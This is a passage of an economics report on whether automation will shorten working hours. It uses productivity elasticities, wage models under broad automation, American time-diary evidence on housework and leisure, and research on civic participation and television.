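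Inequality can also keep hours long in a simpler way, because if most workers' pay stops growing, they have no extra income to spend on free time. This is Friedman's central explanation for why American hours stopped falling in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015). In the series he uses, the American working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, then stopped falling. Median family income grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3 percent a year from then until 2012. He considers other causes, such as slow-moving customs and the shift from farm and factory work to less unpleasant jobs, but these were gradual and cannot explain a sudden halt in the 1970s.

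The elasticity allows a rough check. Since 1973, by Stella's figures, American output per hour has grown about 2.5-fold and ordinary hourly pay only 19 percent. At -0.15, hours should have fallen 13 percent if they follow productivity, taking a 39-hour week to 34. If they follow pay, they should have fallen less than 3 percent, to 38. Friedman's series stood at 38.5 in 2012. (His own pay figures, which end in 2013, show a 5 percent fall since 1973, and would imply no reduction in hours at all.)

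This explanation fits ordinary workers well but not top earners, whose pay grew strongly and who still, as Freeman stresses, came to work longer hours than the low-paid. The rewards for extra effort, or enjoyment of the work itself, better explain their hours. Freeman thinks many people would work more than fifteen hours a week under almost any conditions, for companionship and a sense of purpose as well as money.

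### Cheaper and better entertainment

Some economists look to entertainment to explain shorter working hours, because free time is worth more when there is more to do with it. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021) studied American men aged 21 to 30, whose working hours had fallen more since 2004 than those of older men or of women. Over the same years, these young men moved much of their free time to video games and other recreational computing.

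People with less work play more, so Aguiar and colleagues had to determine whether games drew men away from work or merely filled time they already had. They used time diaries and differences between regions to estimate how people divide extra free time among activities. Young men spent a more than proportional share of any extra free time on computing, which makes it a *leisure luxury*. If their computing time rose even more than their extra free time would predict, the economists inferred that games had improved. They used the size of the excess to calculate how much the improvement had raised the value of time off.

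Aguiar and colleagues conclude that better games and computing reduced the hours young men wanted to work, at a given wage, by 3.2 percent, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. An earlier version of the paper, circulated in 2017, put the effect at 1.5 to 3 percent, which was 38 to 79 percent of the extra fall in young men's hours compared with older men's. Both estimates depend on the excess time young men spent on games and computing being a sign of better games. That excess could also reflect a change in what young men's friends do, or in how acceptable it is to be out of work, and either would appear in the estimate as an improvement in games.

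In *Cheap Thrills*, Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) link the long-run decline in working hours to the falling price of recreation. They fit a model to data from rich countries and find that cheaper recreation can explain a large fraction of the decline. Because hours and recreation prices have both fallen for a century, a link between national averages could easily be a coincidence, so they also compare groups of Americans who buy different kinds of recreation, whose prices have moved differently.

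If cheaper entertainment is part of why people work less, the historical elasticity of -0.15 combines its effect with that of rising productivity. Higher wages alone would then reduce hours by less than that figure implies. Cheap entertainment would also give people whose wages fell a reason to work less. This favours the passive-leisure scenario, because screens would be part of the reason people had more free time.

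### Employers who cannot shorten the week alone

The models so far assume that workers choose their own hours, but most workers have to accept roughly what employers offer. Competition may keep employers from offering shorter hours even when everyone would prefer them. Suppose ten identical firms share a market worth a fixed $10 million a week in proportion to what each produces, and new machines double the output of an hour's work. If all ten halve their hours without cutting pay, each produces as much as before and still earns $1 million. But if nine halve their hours and the tenth does not, the tenth produces twice as much as each of the others and earns about $1.8 million. If only one firm halves its hours, its revenue drops to about $0.5 million. So every firm keeps its hours and still earns $1 million, and workers gain no free time.

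In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary single-author paper, Dasdan (2026) works out the general conditions for this trap. Dasdan proves that if each firm meets an inequality involving its hours and market share, the only stable outcome is for all firms to expand, even though firms and workers would all be better off with joint restraint. A computer proof checker verified the proof, so the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

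The trap depends mostly on the assumption that revenue is fixed. In many markets, doubling output lowers prices, so people buy more and the additional hours produce something they value. The trap is most realistic where firms compete for a limited pool of customers or where rivals abroad can take the work. In Freeman's example of foreign competition, the German union IG Metall agreed in 2006 to lengthen Volkswagen's 29-hour week to as much as 33 or 34 hours with no extra pay, in return for a promise to invest in German plants. The union agreed because the company could otherwise have moved production to cheaper countries.

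Employees can trap one another in a similar way. If the person who stays latest gets the promotion, everyone stays late, and each person's odds are the same as if everyone had gone home at five. INET's *Getting Out of the Rat Race* uses this idea to explain why working hours stopped falling after the early 1980s. A rule that binds everyone would solve both problems. Dasdan cites work by Alesina and colleagues that attributes most of the gap in hours between Europe and the United States to labour regulations, which unions in declining industries promoted with the slogan "work less, work all".

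### Extending the elasticity to a much richer economy

Projected hours equal current hours times the productivity multiple raised to the power of the elasticity. With an elasticity of −0.15, an eightfold rise in productivity multiplies hours by 8^(−0.15), or 0.73. Hours fall by 27 percent, which cuts a 35-hour week to about 26 hours. The same calculation for other elasticities and productivity increases gives the following results.

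| Elasticity of hours | Productivity up 8-fold | Up 10-fold | Up 100-fold | Rise needed for a fall from 35 to 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.12 (Bick and colleagues, hours per worker) | -22% | -24% | -42% | about 1,200-fold |
| -0.15 (long world series, rounded) | -27% | -29% | -50% | about 280-fold |
| -0.18 (long world series, within territories) | -31% | -34% | -56% | about 110-fold |
| -0.20 (Boppart and Krusell) | -34% | -37% | -60% | about 70-fold |

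Recent American history roughly fits the middle of the table. Dasdan calculates that American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007. With an elasticity of -0.15, that implies a 24 percent fall in hours. Annual hours per worker fell by about a fifth between 1929 and 2000.

At 2 percent annual growth, productivity takes 285 years to rise 280-fold. If machines raised growth to 10 percent a year, it would take 59. Small changes in the elasticity greatly change the last column, and the elasticity has not been constant. At about -0.3, its value for the century or so before 1980, a seventeenfold rise would be enough to reach Keynes's fifteen-hour week. The table is therefore best read as showing that ordinary growth, at the average elasticity of the past two centuries, does not produce a fifteen-hour week within anyone's planning horizon.

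### What wages do when machines can do the work

The extrapolation assumes that workers' wages rise with productivity, but under broad automation they may not. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power keeps growing and can do every kind of paid work, though some tasks need more of it than others. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, finds that wages in this economy have a ceiling. If the computing power needed to replace an hour of a bookkeeper's work could produce $30 worth of something else, no firm will pay the bookkeeper more than $30 an hour, however much the rest of the economy grows.

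Restrepo separates *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy and food, without which growth would stall, from *supplementary* work, such as hospitality or live performance. In this economy, machines end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating. Output grows in step with computing power, wages stay under their ceilings, and workers' share of national income shrinks towards zero.

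Restrepo argues that the total wage bill would nonetheless be at least as high as before, because workers could always withdraw into a zone without the new machines and produce what they used to. The argument applies to workers as a group, so some could still lose a great deal. It also assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the automated economy bids up the price of land or energy, workers in the zone can no longer afford to live and produce as they did. Restrepo thinks such losses would be limited, since machines would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

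Korinek and Suh's model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* is less reassuring. It ranks tasks by complexity, and machines automate increasingly complex tasks while the stock of capital grows. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages may fall earlier if automation outpaces capital growth and leaves too many people competing for the remaining tasks. Scarce resources that nobody can reproduce can make the decline worse.

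In Restrepo's model, as in the other, workers lose the premium for being scarce when machines take over the last of their tasks, and the loss is sudden if cheap computing power is already available when the software arrives. The models' conclusions differ partly because Restrepo compares the final state with an economy that has no computing power at all. Neither model estimates how likely each path is.

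### Three cases for hours

The worker from the first example shows how each path would affect hours. Her tastes stay the same, and only her wage and her other income change.

| Case | Hourly wage | Other weekly income | Hours she chooses | Total weekly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | none | 40 | $800 |
| Wage doubles | $40 | none | 36 | $1,440 |
| Wage halves, with a transfer | $10 | $800 | 23 | $1,030 |
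| Wage halves, with a larger transfer | $10 | $1,600 | 15.5 | $1,755 |
| Wage halves, nothing else | $10 | none | 44 | $444 |
| Wage falls by nine-tenths, nothing else | $2 | none | 57 | $113 |

If wages rise, hours decline slowly, as they have in the past, but under Restrepo's wage ceiling the decline would stop. If a worker's wage levels off at twice its present value, she works 36 hours a week whether the economy is ten or a thousand times as large, unless she also gets a share of the income from the machines. Some people's hours could rise before wages reach the ceiling. Restrepo expects large temporary premiums for workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do, and people who know that their high pay will soon end have good reason to work long weeks while it lasts.

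If wages fall while transfers or income from capital rise, the income and substitution effects both reduce work. A worker is richer, so she wants more time off, and each hour off costs her less in lost wages. In this example, she reaches Keynes's fifteen hours or so when her income has only about doubled. At the historical elasticity, productivity would have to rise about 550-fold to shorten a 40-hour week that much. People with enough other income might stop working altogether, as Boppart and Krusell acknowledge. Restrepo suggests the money could come from a universal income or public ownership of computing power, but either is a political choice that the model doesn't predict.

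The exact hours in this case are uncertain because they depend on the income effect alone. With the alternative tastes described earlier, which fit the historical elasticity equally well, the larger transfer leaves her working 23 hours instead of 15.5. Studies of lottery winners are a better guide than two centuries of rising wages, since winners get richer without a change in their hourly pay.

If wages fall and no other income replaces the lost pay, the income effect lengthens the week. The worker in the model works 44 hours for a little over half her former income, and at a tenth of her old wage she works 57. The long hours in poor countries show that people respond to low pay this way. Most workers there are self-employed, though, many of them on farms, and can add hours without asking anyone. The model gives the hours she would like to work, but in an automated economy she would need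 land, customers or an employer to work them. At $2 an hour an employer may not bother to train or supervise her, and she could well end up with no work.

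## Time diaries: what people did with the hours freed

Time diaries, unlike records of working hours, show whether people spent their freed hours on rest or on cooking, school and the care of relatives. American diaries show that household machines at first saved little time for the women who used them, and that adults in the middle of life gained little lasting leisure from their freed hours.

### How a time diary works

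The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) covers 2025. Interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 or over and asked them to list everything they did from 4 a.m. the day before to 4 a.m. on the day of the call, and how long each activity took. For most activities, the interviewers also asked where the person was and who else was there. People who did two things at once had to choose the main one. Coders then sorted the activities into 17 main categories, such as household activities or leisure and sports.

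Each person reports on a single day, which reveals little about that person, but thousands of these days give a good picture of a population. Half the interviews cover weekends, so statisticians weight the answers to represent a normal week. Americans averaged only 3.0 hours of work a day in 2025 because the figure includes Sundays, students and retired people. Full-time workers averaged 8.5 hours on the weekdays they worked.

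Most other surveys ask people how many hours they usually work, and many answer with a round number such as 40. Aguiar and Hurst point out in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* that people report more paid work in such surveys than in diaries. A diary day has to add up to 24 hours, so anyone who exaggerates work must understate something else, such as sleep or television. Recalling yesterday for a diary is also easier than averaging a year.

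Time diaries undercount holidays. An interviewer calls about a particular day of the week and, if nobody answers, tries again a week later, so a family away for a fortnight rarely reports any of it. The surveys may also miss people who are too busy to answer the phone. The first large national diary survey in the United States dates from 1965. For earlier decades, economists rely on smaller studies, mostly of housewives.

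### Machines in the home

Housework is a good first test of whether labour-saving machines free time, because the usual obstacles to shorter hours do not apply. A housewife who washed the clothes faster had no employer to claim the time she saved and no competitor to undercut her.

In *Time Spent in Housework* (1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek compared diaries that American women without paid jobs had kept from the 1920s to the 1960s, the decades when electricity, running water, washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators reached ordinary homes. Their housework took about 52 hours a week in the mid-1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

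In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that many new household devices saved housewives little time because they replaced somebody else's work. A closed iron stove burned less wood than an open hearth, so men and boys had much less to chop and carry, but the woman still cooked, and she could now cook several dishes at once. Piped water saved children the work of fetching it. As servants became scarce, middle-class housewives used machines to do what maids had done.

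Other tasks moved back to the household. City families had often sent their washing to a commercial laundry or paid a laundress, but the electric washing machine made it cheaper for the wife to do it herself. Shops that had delivered groceries stopped once customers had cars, and wives drove to the shops instead. Families also changed their clothes more often and expected cleaner floors and more varied meals.

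A made-up example shows how these causes combine. Suppose a week's wash takes eight hours by hand and three with a machine. If the family then wears twice as many clean clothes, the wash takes six hours, so three of the five hours saved have gone into cleaner clothes. If a laundress used to do the wash and the housewife now does it herself, the total labour has fallen by two hours, but the housewife's has risen by six.

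Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked early diary studies to modern surveys to estimate housework for the whole population, including men and employed women. Ramey and Francis (2009) combined her estimates with records of market work. The table gives their weekly hours for Americans aged 25 to 54. Leisure is the time left after market work, home production, school, commuting, and 77 hours a week of sleep and other personal care.

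| Hours a week, ages 25 to 54 | 1900 | 1930 | 1960 | 1980 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, market work | 49.4 | 44.7 | 40.8 | 36.3 | 36.8 |
| Men, home production | 3.7 | 5.8 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| Women, market work | 7.9 | 10.1 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 26.1 |
| Women, home production | 50.4 | 45.9 | 42.4 | 32.5 | 31.1 |
| Both sexes, market work plus home production | 55.6 | 53.2 | 54.1 | 51.2 | 55.6 |
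| Both sexes, leisure | 32.5 | 35.1 | 34.2 | 37.1 | 32.2 |

Ramey found that women's home production fell by three and a half hours between 1930 and 1960, while Vanek found no fall among housewives. The results differ partly because Ramey's average includes women with jobs, who do less housework and were growing in number. She also adjusted the early figures for family size and schooling, because the housewives who kept diaries in the 1920s were not typical.

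The large fall in women's home production came later, between 1960 and 1990, when it dropped by 12 hours and their market work rose by about 11. The main appliances had spread long before. The economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu have argued that household technology drew women into paid work. The timing is consistent with their argument, since a woman may own a machine for years before using the time it could save to take a job. But it also suggests that housework grew to fill the time while women stayed at home, and that they cut it mainly when they had something else to do with the hours.

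Men took over some of the housework that women gave up. Between 1900 and 2005, men aged 25 to 54 added nearly 14 hours of home production a week, while women shed 19. The average for both sexes together fell only slightly, from 26.0 hours to 24.3. Including market work, this age group worked 55.6 hours a week in both years, and women worked more than men in both. *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, extends the comparison to 2023.

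The machines brought benefits that these totals don't measure. Laundry and heating are far less exhausting than they were, as Ramey and Francis acknowledge, and families are cleaner and better fed. The early figures are also uncertain. There was no national time-diary survey in 1900, and the estimate for men that year comes from studies of the 1920s. When Ramey and Francis replaced their doubtful assumptions with extreme ones, their estimate of average leisure in the first two decades of the century fell by three hours a week, and they say that opposite assumptions could raise it by at least two hours.

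Housework supports the continued-work scenario in one respect, because it shows people using a machine to raise their standards even when nobody else takes the gain. The comparison is limited because every machine in the record left part of the job to a person. Somebody still has to sort, hang and fold clothes when using a washing machine, but if a robot did the entire wash, higher standards would not create more work for people.

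### How much leisure grew after 1965

Economists disagree about how to count sleep, school and care for other people, which fall outside both market work and housework. Their choices account for most of the difference between the two best-known estimates of American leisure.

Aguiar and Hurst give the larger estimate. They linked five national diary surveys from 1965 to 2003 and studied non-retired people aged 21 to 65. They held age, education and the presence of children constant, so that an ageing population with fewer children would not look like a change in behaviour. Men's market work, including commuting and breaks, fell by 11.6 hours a week, and their housework rose by 3.7. Women's market work rose by about 3 hours and their housework fell by 11. Market work and housework combined therefore fell by 7.9 hours for men and 7.7 for women.

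Aguiar and Hurst (2007) used four definitions of leisure because they could not settle on one. The narrowest includes television, socialising, sport, reading, playing with children, gardening and pets. The second adds sleep, meals and personal care, and the third adds the rest of child care. The broadest includes all time outside market work and housework. They estimated that men gained roughly 6 to 9 hours of leisure a week and women 4 to 8, depending on the definition, and compared this to an extra five to ten weeks of holiday a year. Almost none of the men's gain went to sleep, meals and personal care, so most of it was time for entertainment and other people.

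Ramey (2007), in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?*, reanalyzed the same data and cut the estimate to 1 to 4 hours for men and 3 to 5 for women. On the broadest definition of leisure, two changes reduce the gain for both sexes together from 8.3 hours to 4.0.

The first concerns lunch. Coders of the early surveys recorded meals and breaks at work separately, and Aguiar and Hurst counted them as work. Coders of the 2003 survey recorded a lunch break as eating, which Aguiar and Hurst counted as leisure. A worker whose lunch break had not changed would therefore seem to have gained leisure. Ramey is plainly right that these breaks should be counted consistently, which removes 2.3 hours of the gain.

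Ramey's other change, which removes 1.9 hours, is a matter of judgement. She counts feeding, washing and dressing children, and caring for other adults, as work in the home, partly because people can pay someone else to do these things. She also cites a 1985 survey in which Americans rated their enjoyment of activities from 0 to 10. They gave ordinary child care 6.4, paid work 7.0 and playing with children 8.8. Aguiar and Hurst answer that hardly anyone pays others to bring up their children entirely, so parents' time with their children is different from time spent on laundry.

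Possible flaws in the surveys make the question harder to answer. Reported child care jumped between 1993 and 2003, and Aguiar and Hurst suspect that the 2003 survey recorded it more thoroughly. Diaries that children kept in 1997 and 2002 showed parents' time with them rising by at most half an hour a week. Ramey instead thinks the 1993 survey was faulty and points to a 1998 survey that narrows the jump. More thorough recording in 2003 would lower measured leisure if child care counts as work and raise it if child care counts as leisure.

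Ramey's corrections also change when the gain occurred. By Aguiar and Hurst's broadest measure, a little over half of the increase had come by 1985, and leisure continued to grow afterward. With the corrections, more than nine-tenths had come by 1985. On the narrower measure that includes sleep and meals, leisure rose by 4.4 hours up to 1985 and then fell by 2.3. On balance, working-age Americans gained a few hours a week in the twenty years after 1965 and little or nothing in the twenty after that, although output per hour kept rising.

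### A century of leisure

Ramey and Francis's estimate for the whole century is smaller still. It includes everyone aged 14 or over and treats formal education as work. In 1900 the average person did 27.7 hours of market work a week, 0.8 of school, 22.8 of home production and about 2.9 of commuting. That left 36.9 hours of leisure out of the 91 that remained after personal care. By 2005 market work had fallen by 4.7 hours, but school had risen by 1.9 and home production had barely changed, which left 40.6 hours of leisure. Leisure grew by about a tenth in 105 years, while hourly productivity grew about ninefold.

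The effect of counting school as work is clearest for teenagers. Averaged over the whole year, Americans aged 14 to 17 did 17.8 fewer hours of market work a week in 2005 than in 1900, and 17.7 more hours of schoolwork. If school counts as work, they gained five hours of leisure a week, which came from doing fewer chores. Counting school as leisure makes the gain far larger.

People aged 65 and over gained the most leisure, 14 hours a week, because far fewer of them still worked for pay. Longer lives also increased lifetime leisure. Ramey and Francis calculate that someone born in 1890 who survived to 14 could expect about 96,000 hours of leisure in the rest of life, compared with about 143,000 for someone born in 2000. Nearly all of the increase comes from extra years, since the share of life that goes to leisure rose only from 24 to 26 percent. Americans have mostly taken their additional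 free time at the end of life, after they stop working.

For people aged 25 to 54 the two accounts differ more sharply. In Ramey and Francis's figures, this group gained five hours of leisure between 1900 and 1980, lost them all by 2005, and ended two hours below its 1960 level. Aguiar and Hurst, who cover a broader range of ages, report large gains from 1965 to 2003. Classification explains part of the gap. Ramey and Francis also take hours of market work from household surveys that ask about the working week, which give higher figures than diaries, and they do not hold the make-up of the population constant. Diaries are better evidence on how long people work, so the loss since 1980 may be smaller than Ramey and Francis found. Neither account shows an increase close to the one Keynes expected.

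### Leisure and education

In 1965 Americans had about the same amount of leisure whatever their education. Men who had gone beyond high school and men who had not both did about 52 hours of market work a week, including commuting and breaks, and their leisure differed by about an hour. By 2003 less-educated men had cut their market work by 14.4 hours and more-educated men by 8.5. Women also diverged by education, because more-educated women took on more paid work.

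The gap is widest between the least and most educated. By Ramey's corrected figures, weekly leisure, including sleep and meals, rose by 7 hours between 1965 and 2003 for men who had not finished high school and fell by 4 for men with a college degree. Women who had not finished high school gained 6 hours, and those with a college degree lost nearly 2. Her corrections halve the average gain but barely change this divergence, which makes it one of the firmer findings in the field. In *The Increase in Leisure Inequality* (2009), Aguiar and Hurst estimate that weekly leisure since the mid-1960s rose by 8 hours for Americans without a high school diploma and fell by 6 for the college-educated, with an average gain of about 4.

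The makeup of the education groups changed over this period. In 1965, 73 percent of the sample had a high school education or less, and in 2003 only 42 percent did. People who left school early in recent decades may differ from those who did so when it was normal. Aguiar and Hurst reply that the whole distribution of leisure spread out, including the gap between the person with the most leisure and the person in the middle, which does not depend on schooling.

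Leisure therefore became more unequal, with the workers whose wages rose fastest gaining the least free time or losing some. The income effect alone would have produced the reverse. The pattern could reflect steep rewards for long hours at the top, better games and computing for men whose wages stood still, or a shortage of jobs. Between 1965 and 2003, leisure rose by only 3.6 hours a week for employed men and by about 12 for men without jobs, although the 1965 sample included just 17 men without jobs.

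A man who chooses a shorter week and a man whose factory has closed may fill in identical diaries, so we cannot use the averages to tell the shared-leisure scenario from the idleness scenario. Treating the rise in leisure among less-educated men as a benefit of progress requires evidence that they wanted it.

The same split in leisure by education appeared in Britain, where the sociologist Jonathan Gershuny compared national diaries from 1961, 1983–84 and 2001 in *Busyness as the Badge of Honor for the New Superordinate Working Class* (2005). He interprets it as a change in how people show high status, from a life of leisure to a demanding job. The British result makes it less likely that American tax cuts or labour law alone caused the divergence. It also complicates Keynes's use of the rich as an advance guard, since many of the best-paid people of the past few decades have chosen long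 hours or felt obliged to accept them.

### An average day in 2025

Americans aged 15 and over averaged 5.2 hours of leisure and sport a day in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Men averaged 5.6 hours and women 4.8. These figures include television, games, reading, sport, relaxing, seeing other people and travel to any of these, but not meals, phone calls, worship or volunteering. People aged 35 to 44 averaged 3.9 hours, and those over 75 averaged 7.4. Employed adults living with a child under six averaged 3.2 hours, compared with 4.5 for employed adults without children at home.

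Television took 2.6 hours, half of the total. Socialising fell from 41 minutes in 2015 to 35, and the share of people who did any on a given day fell from 38 to 30 percent. Games and computer use for fun rose from 25 to 37 minutes, and 15- to 19-year-olds averaged an hour and a half. That category includes board games as well as video games and social media, so not all of it is screen time. Socialising includes only contact in person. Texting and video calls are counted separately, so they may have replaced some of the six lost minutes.

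The 2025 figures include no diaries for 30 September to 11 November, because interviewers stopped work during the federal government shutdown. The Bureau gave extra weight to the diaries from 12 November to 30 December so that they would represent the whole quarter. It says its past data have varied little with the seasons, but it cannot measure the effect of the gap. The reweighted weeks include Thanksgiving and Christmas, and people socialise for about 55 minutes a day on weekends and holidays, against 26 on weekdays. If the gap affected the 2025 socialising figure, it probably made it too high, so the shutdown is unlikely to explain the fall since 2015.

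Comparing weekdays with weekends gives a rough test of what people do when they have less paid work. On an average weekend day or holiday, people spent 3.15 fewer hours on work and related activities than on a weekday. They spent 1.9 more hours on leisure, 0.9 more on personal care, nearly all of it sleep, and 0.4 more on household activities. Small gains and losses elsewhere cancelled out. Half of the extra leisure went to television and a quarter to socialising, while sport and exercise gained only about a minute.

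Television is the largest single use of the freed time, which gives the passive-leisure scenario some support. But on weekends people also spent twice as long with friends and family as on weekdays, and they caught up on sleep. Weekends are a break from work, and people who had rested enough might use a fourth or fifth free day differently.

### What diaries leave out

A diary records how long someone watched television but not whether they enjoyed it, a gap the 1985 ratings partly fill. Television scored 7.8, above hobbies (7.3) and exercise (7.2) but below reading (8.3) and visiting people (8.2). Paid work scored 7.0, cleaning the house 4.9 and laundry 4.8. By these ratings, replacing an hour of cleaning with television improves enjoyment much more than replacing an hour of paid work. Much of the leisure that women gained after 1965 replaced housework. Broad automation would mostly replace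 paid work, so the same number of freed hours might add less enjoyment than it did then.

The ratings are averages, and the fifth hour of television in a day may be much less enjoyable than the first. They measure pleasure in the activity and leave out whatever a job or a demanding hobby adds to the rest of life. They are also forty years old and predate social media.

The diaries also generally record only a person's main activity. Someone who scrolls through a phone while watching a film reports only the film, so the 37 minutes of games and computer use may greatly understate how much people use a second screen. The Bureau makes one exception, for the care of children under 13. Adults who live with such a child have one in their care for 5.1 hours a day while mainly doing something else, and 1.9 of those hours count as leisure, so a parent's evening looking after a child can look the same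 in the totals as a single person's free evening.

The largest gap concerns the amount of free time. The changes that economists have traced since 1965 amount to a few hours a week, spread over decades, whereas a fifteen-hour week would give full-time workers more than twenty extra hours. The people who already have that much free time are mostly old, out of work or in poor health, and what they do with it partly reflects those conditions. Even careful studies of how people divide one extra free hour, such as the one that found young men spending theirs on computer games, describe people whose friends were still at work. People can socialise only when others are free too, which may be why socialising doubles at weekends. If everyone's week shortened together, company would be easier to find than it is now for one person with a weekday off.

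## Civic participation as free time grew

Americans gained a few hours of free time a week between 1965 and 1985, but the time they gave to clubs and other organisations fell by roughly half. The political scientist Robert Putnam estimated that decline from time diaries in *Tuning In, Tuning Out* (1995). It is a large counterexample to the idea that more free time is enough to increase civic participation, and the civic-renewal scenario has to account for it. Some other cause may have reduced participation by enough to hide any benefit from the extra time.

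### The rise and fall of American associations

In his 1999 lecture *Civic Disengagement in Contemporary America*, Putnam traced the membership of organisations with local chapters across the twentieth century. He measured membership as a share of the people who could have joined, such as Catholic men for the Knights of Columbus or country children for the 4-H youth clubs. For nearly all the organisations, this share rose from 1900 to about 1960, roughly doubling after 1945, then stalled and fell. The women's clubs peaked in 1957, the American Medical Association in 1961 and the Optimists, a service club, in 1980.

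The working week shortened during much of that rise, so free time and associations grew together for decades before their trends diverged. The one interruption was the Depression of the 1930s, when many organisations lost half their members in four or five years, although millions of people suddenly had more free time than they wanted.

Records of old organisations cannot show whether people moved to new ones, so Putnam used two commercial surveys. Roughly every month for 25 years, the polling firm Roper asked 1,000 Americans which of twelve civic or political activities they had done in the past year. Between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, the share who had served as a club officer fell by about 40 percent and the share who had attended a public meeting by 35 percent. The share who had done at least one of the twelve fell by about 25 percent. The market research firm DDB asked people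 how often they went to club meetings, and the average dropped from twelve a year in 1975 to five in 1999.

In the Roper surveys, activities that people can do alone, such as signing a petition, fell by only 10 to 15 percent, while activities that need other people fell by 40 to 50 percent. Putnam suggests that small individual withdrawals multiply when an activity needs several people. If each of two people is three-quarters as likely as before to turn up, and they decide independently, the chance that both do so falls by 44 percent. By the same arithmetic, if a shorter week made everyone a little more available, meetings could gain proportionally more than any one person's participation.

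### How large the decline was

Putnam made his argument famous with the example of bowling, which more Americans were playing even as fewer joined leagues. The columnist Robert Samuelson (1995), in *The "Bowling alone" Phenomenon is Bunk*, replied that softball, also a team sport, had been gaining players. Other critics pointed to Alcoholics Anonymous, book clubs and the parents who stand together at children's football matches. In CommonWealth Beacon's *Robert Putnam on the decline of civic life*, Putnam accepts that his first article covered only a few of the ways people connect, but says the fuller data showed a deeper and broader decline. The Roper questions partly answer the objection because they covered any club or local organisation, old or new, but they would still miss groups that people do not think of as clubs.

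The economists Costa and Kahn argue in *Understanding the American Decline in Social Capital, 1952-1998* (2002) that the decline in social capital has been overstated. They find that 77 percent of Americans aged 25 to 54 belonged to at least one organisation in 1974, and 72 percent in 1994. Membership in church groups fell the most, while membership in professional associations rose from 15 to 23 percent. When a government survey asked people in 1974 whether they had volunteered during the previous twelve months, 29 percent said yes, compared with 26 percent in 1989. In the DDB data, volunteering among married people fell during the 1970s but was back at its 1975 level by 1998.

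These figures are compatible with Putnam's because they count different things. Someone who drops from three clubs to one, or from twelve meetings a year to five, is still a member. Americans seem to have cut back on their commitments more than they gave them up entirely. Survey wording also affects the results a great deal. In a 1990 Gallup survey, 54 percent of adults had volunteered in the past year, compared with 20 percent in the government's survey a year earlier, so only trends within a single survey mean much.

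The American decline does not seem to have been widespread among rich countries. Costa and Kahn list studies that found participation rising in Britain from 1951 to 1991, membership rising in Sweden from 1955 to 1994, and no trend in the Netherlands from 1970 to 1988. Western Europeans cut their working hours much more than Americans did in the later part of that period, so extra time may have helped them keep joining groups. But these studies did not adjust for rising education, and more educated people tend to join more. Costa and Kahn also find smaller declines in the United States without that adjustment. The three European countries also differ from the United States in many ways besides working hours.

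### Work, television and generations as causes

In his 1999 lecture Putnam estimated that changes in working patterns, chiefly the growth of two-career families, account for only about 10 percent of the decline in American civic participation. He attributed another 10 percent to suburban sprawl, about a third to entertainment television and about half to the replacement of one generation by the next. The last two shares overlap because the later generations grew up with television. In *Bowling Alone* (2000) he lowered television's share to a quarter.

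Putnam attributed a small share of the decline in civic participation to work because people with jobs belonged to slightly more groups than people without, and workers with longer hours belonged to more groups than those with shorter hours. People who worked long hours watched almost 30 percent less television than everyone else but spent just as much time on organisations. Membership also fell as fast among people outside the labour force as among full-time workers. Putnam did not claim that long hours cause people to join groups, since energetic people may do more of everything. But the evidence makes it hard to blame the decline on a shortage of time.

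The generational share comes from comparing people by year of birth. After adjusting for education, Putnam found that Americans born in the early 1920s belonged to about 1.9 associations each, compared with 1.1 for those born in the late 1960s. When he followed each group through surveys from 1972 to 1994, he found hardly any sign that people joined more as they aged. He concluded that people born between about 1910 and 1940 were unusually civic throughout their lives. Many of them retired during the survey period and gained a lot of free time, yet their average membership did not rise. However, a decline that affected all ages at once could have hidden a modest gain in membership.

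Half of the decline was generational, but that does not explain why later generations joined less. Putnam mainly suspected television, which reached about 10 percent of American homes in 1950 and 90 percent by 1959, so the civic generation was the last to grow up without it. He found that, at the same level of education, people who read newspapers more than average and watched less television belonged to 76 percent more organisations than people with the opposite habits. But this correlation may arise because people who dislike meetings watch more television.

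Researchers can get round this problem by comparing places that received television at different times. Putnam cites a study by the psychologist Tannis Williams of three Canadian towns, where the arrival of television reduced participation in social and community activities among people of all ages. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) compares American cities that got their first stations in different years, and finds that television lowered turnout by enough to explain between a quarter and a half of the fall since the 1950s. The effect was largest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered closely and television hardly at all. Newspaper reading and radio listening also dropped when television arrived. People therefore seem to have voted less mainly because they learned less about politics, rather than because television used up their time.

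Olken's *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009) compared Indonesian villages where mountains blocked some signals with villages that had better reception. People in the villages with better reception spent more time on television and radio, took part in fewer social activities and reported less trust in others. Olken found no difference in the discussions at village meetings or in corruption on a road project. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) studied the spread of Silvio Berlusconi's private channels across Italy in the early 1980s. Towns that received the channels early gave his party about one percentage point more of the vote in 1994, and people who had access to them as children were less engaged in civic life as adults.

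These experiments are the best evidence for the worry behind the passive-leisure scenario, that home entertainment can draw people away from shared activities. The effects were moderate and depended on what television replaced. The experiments cover only television's early years, so they give only a rough idea of how social media or video games would affect people with much more free time.

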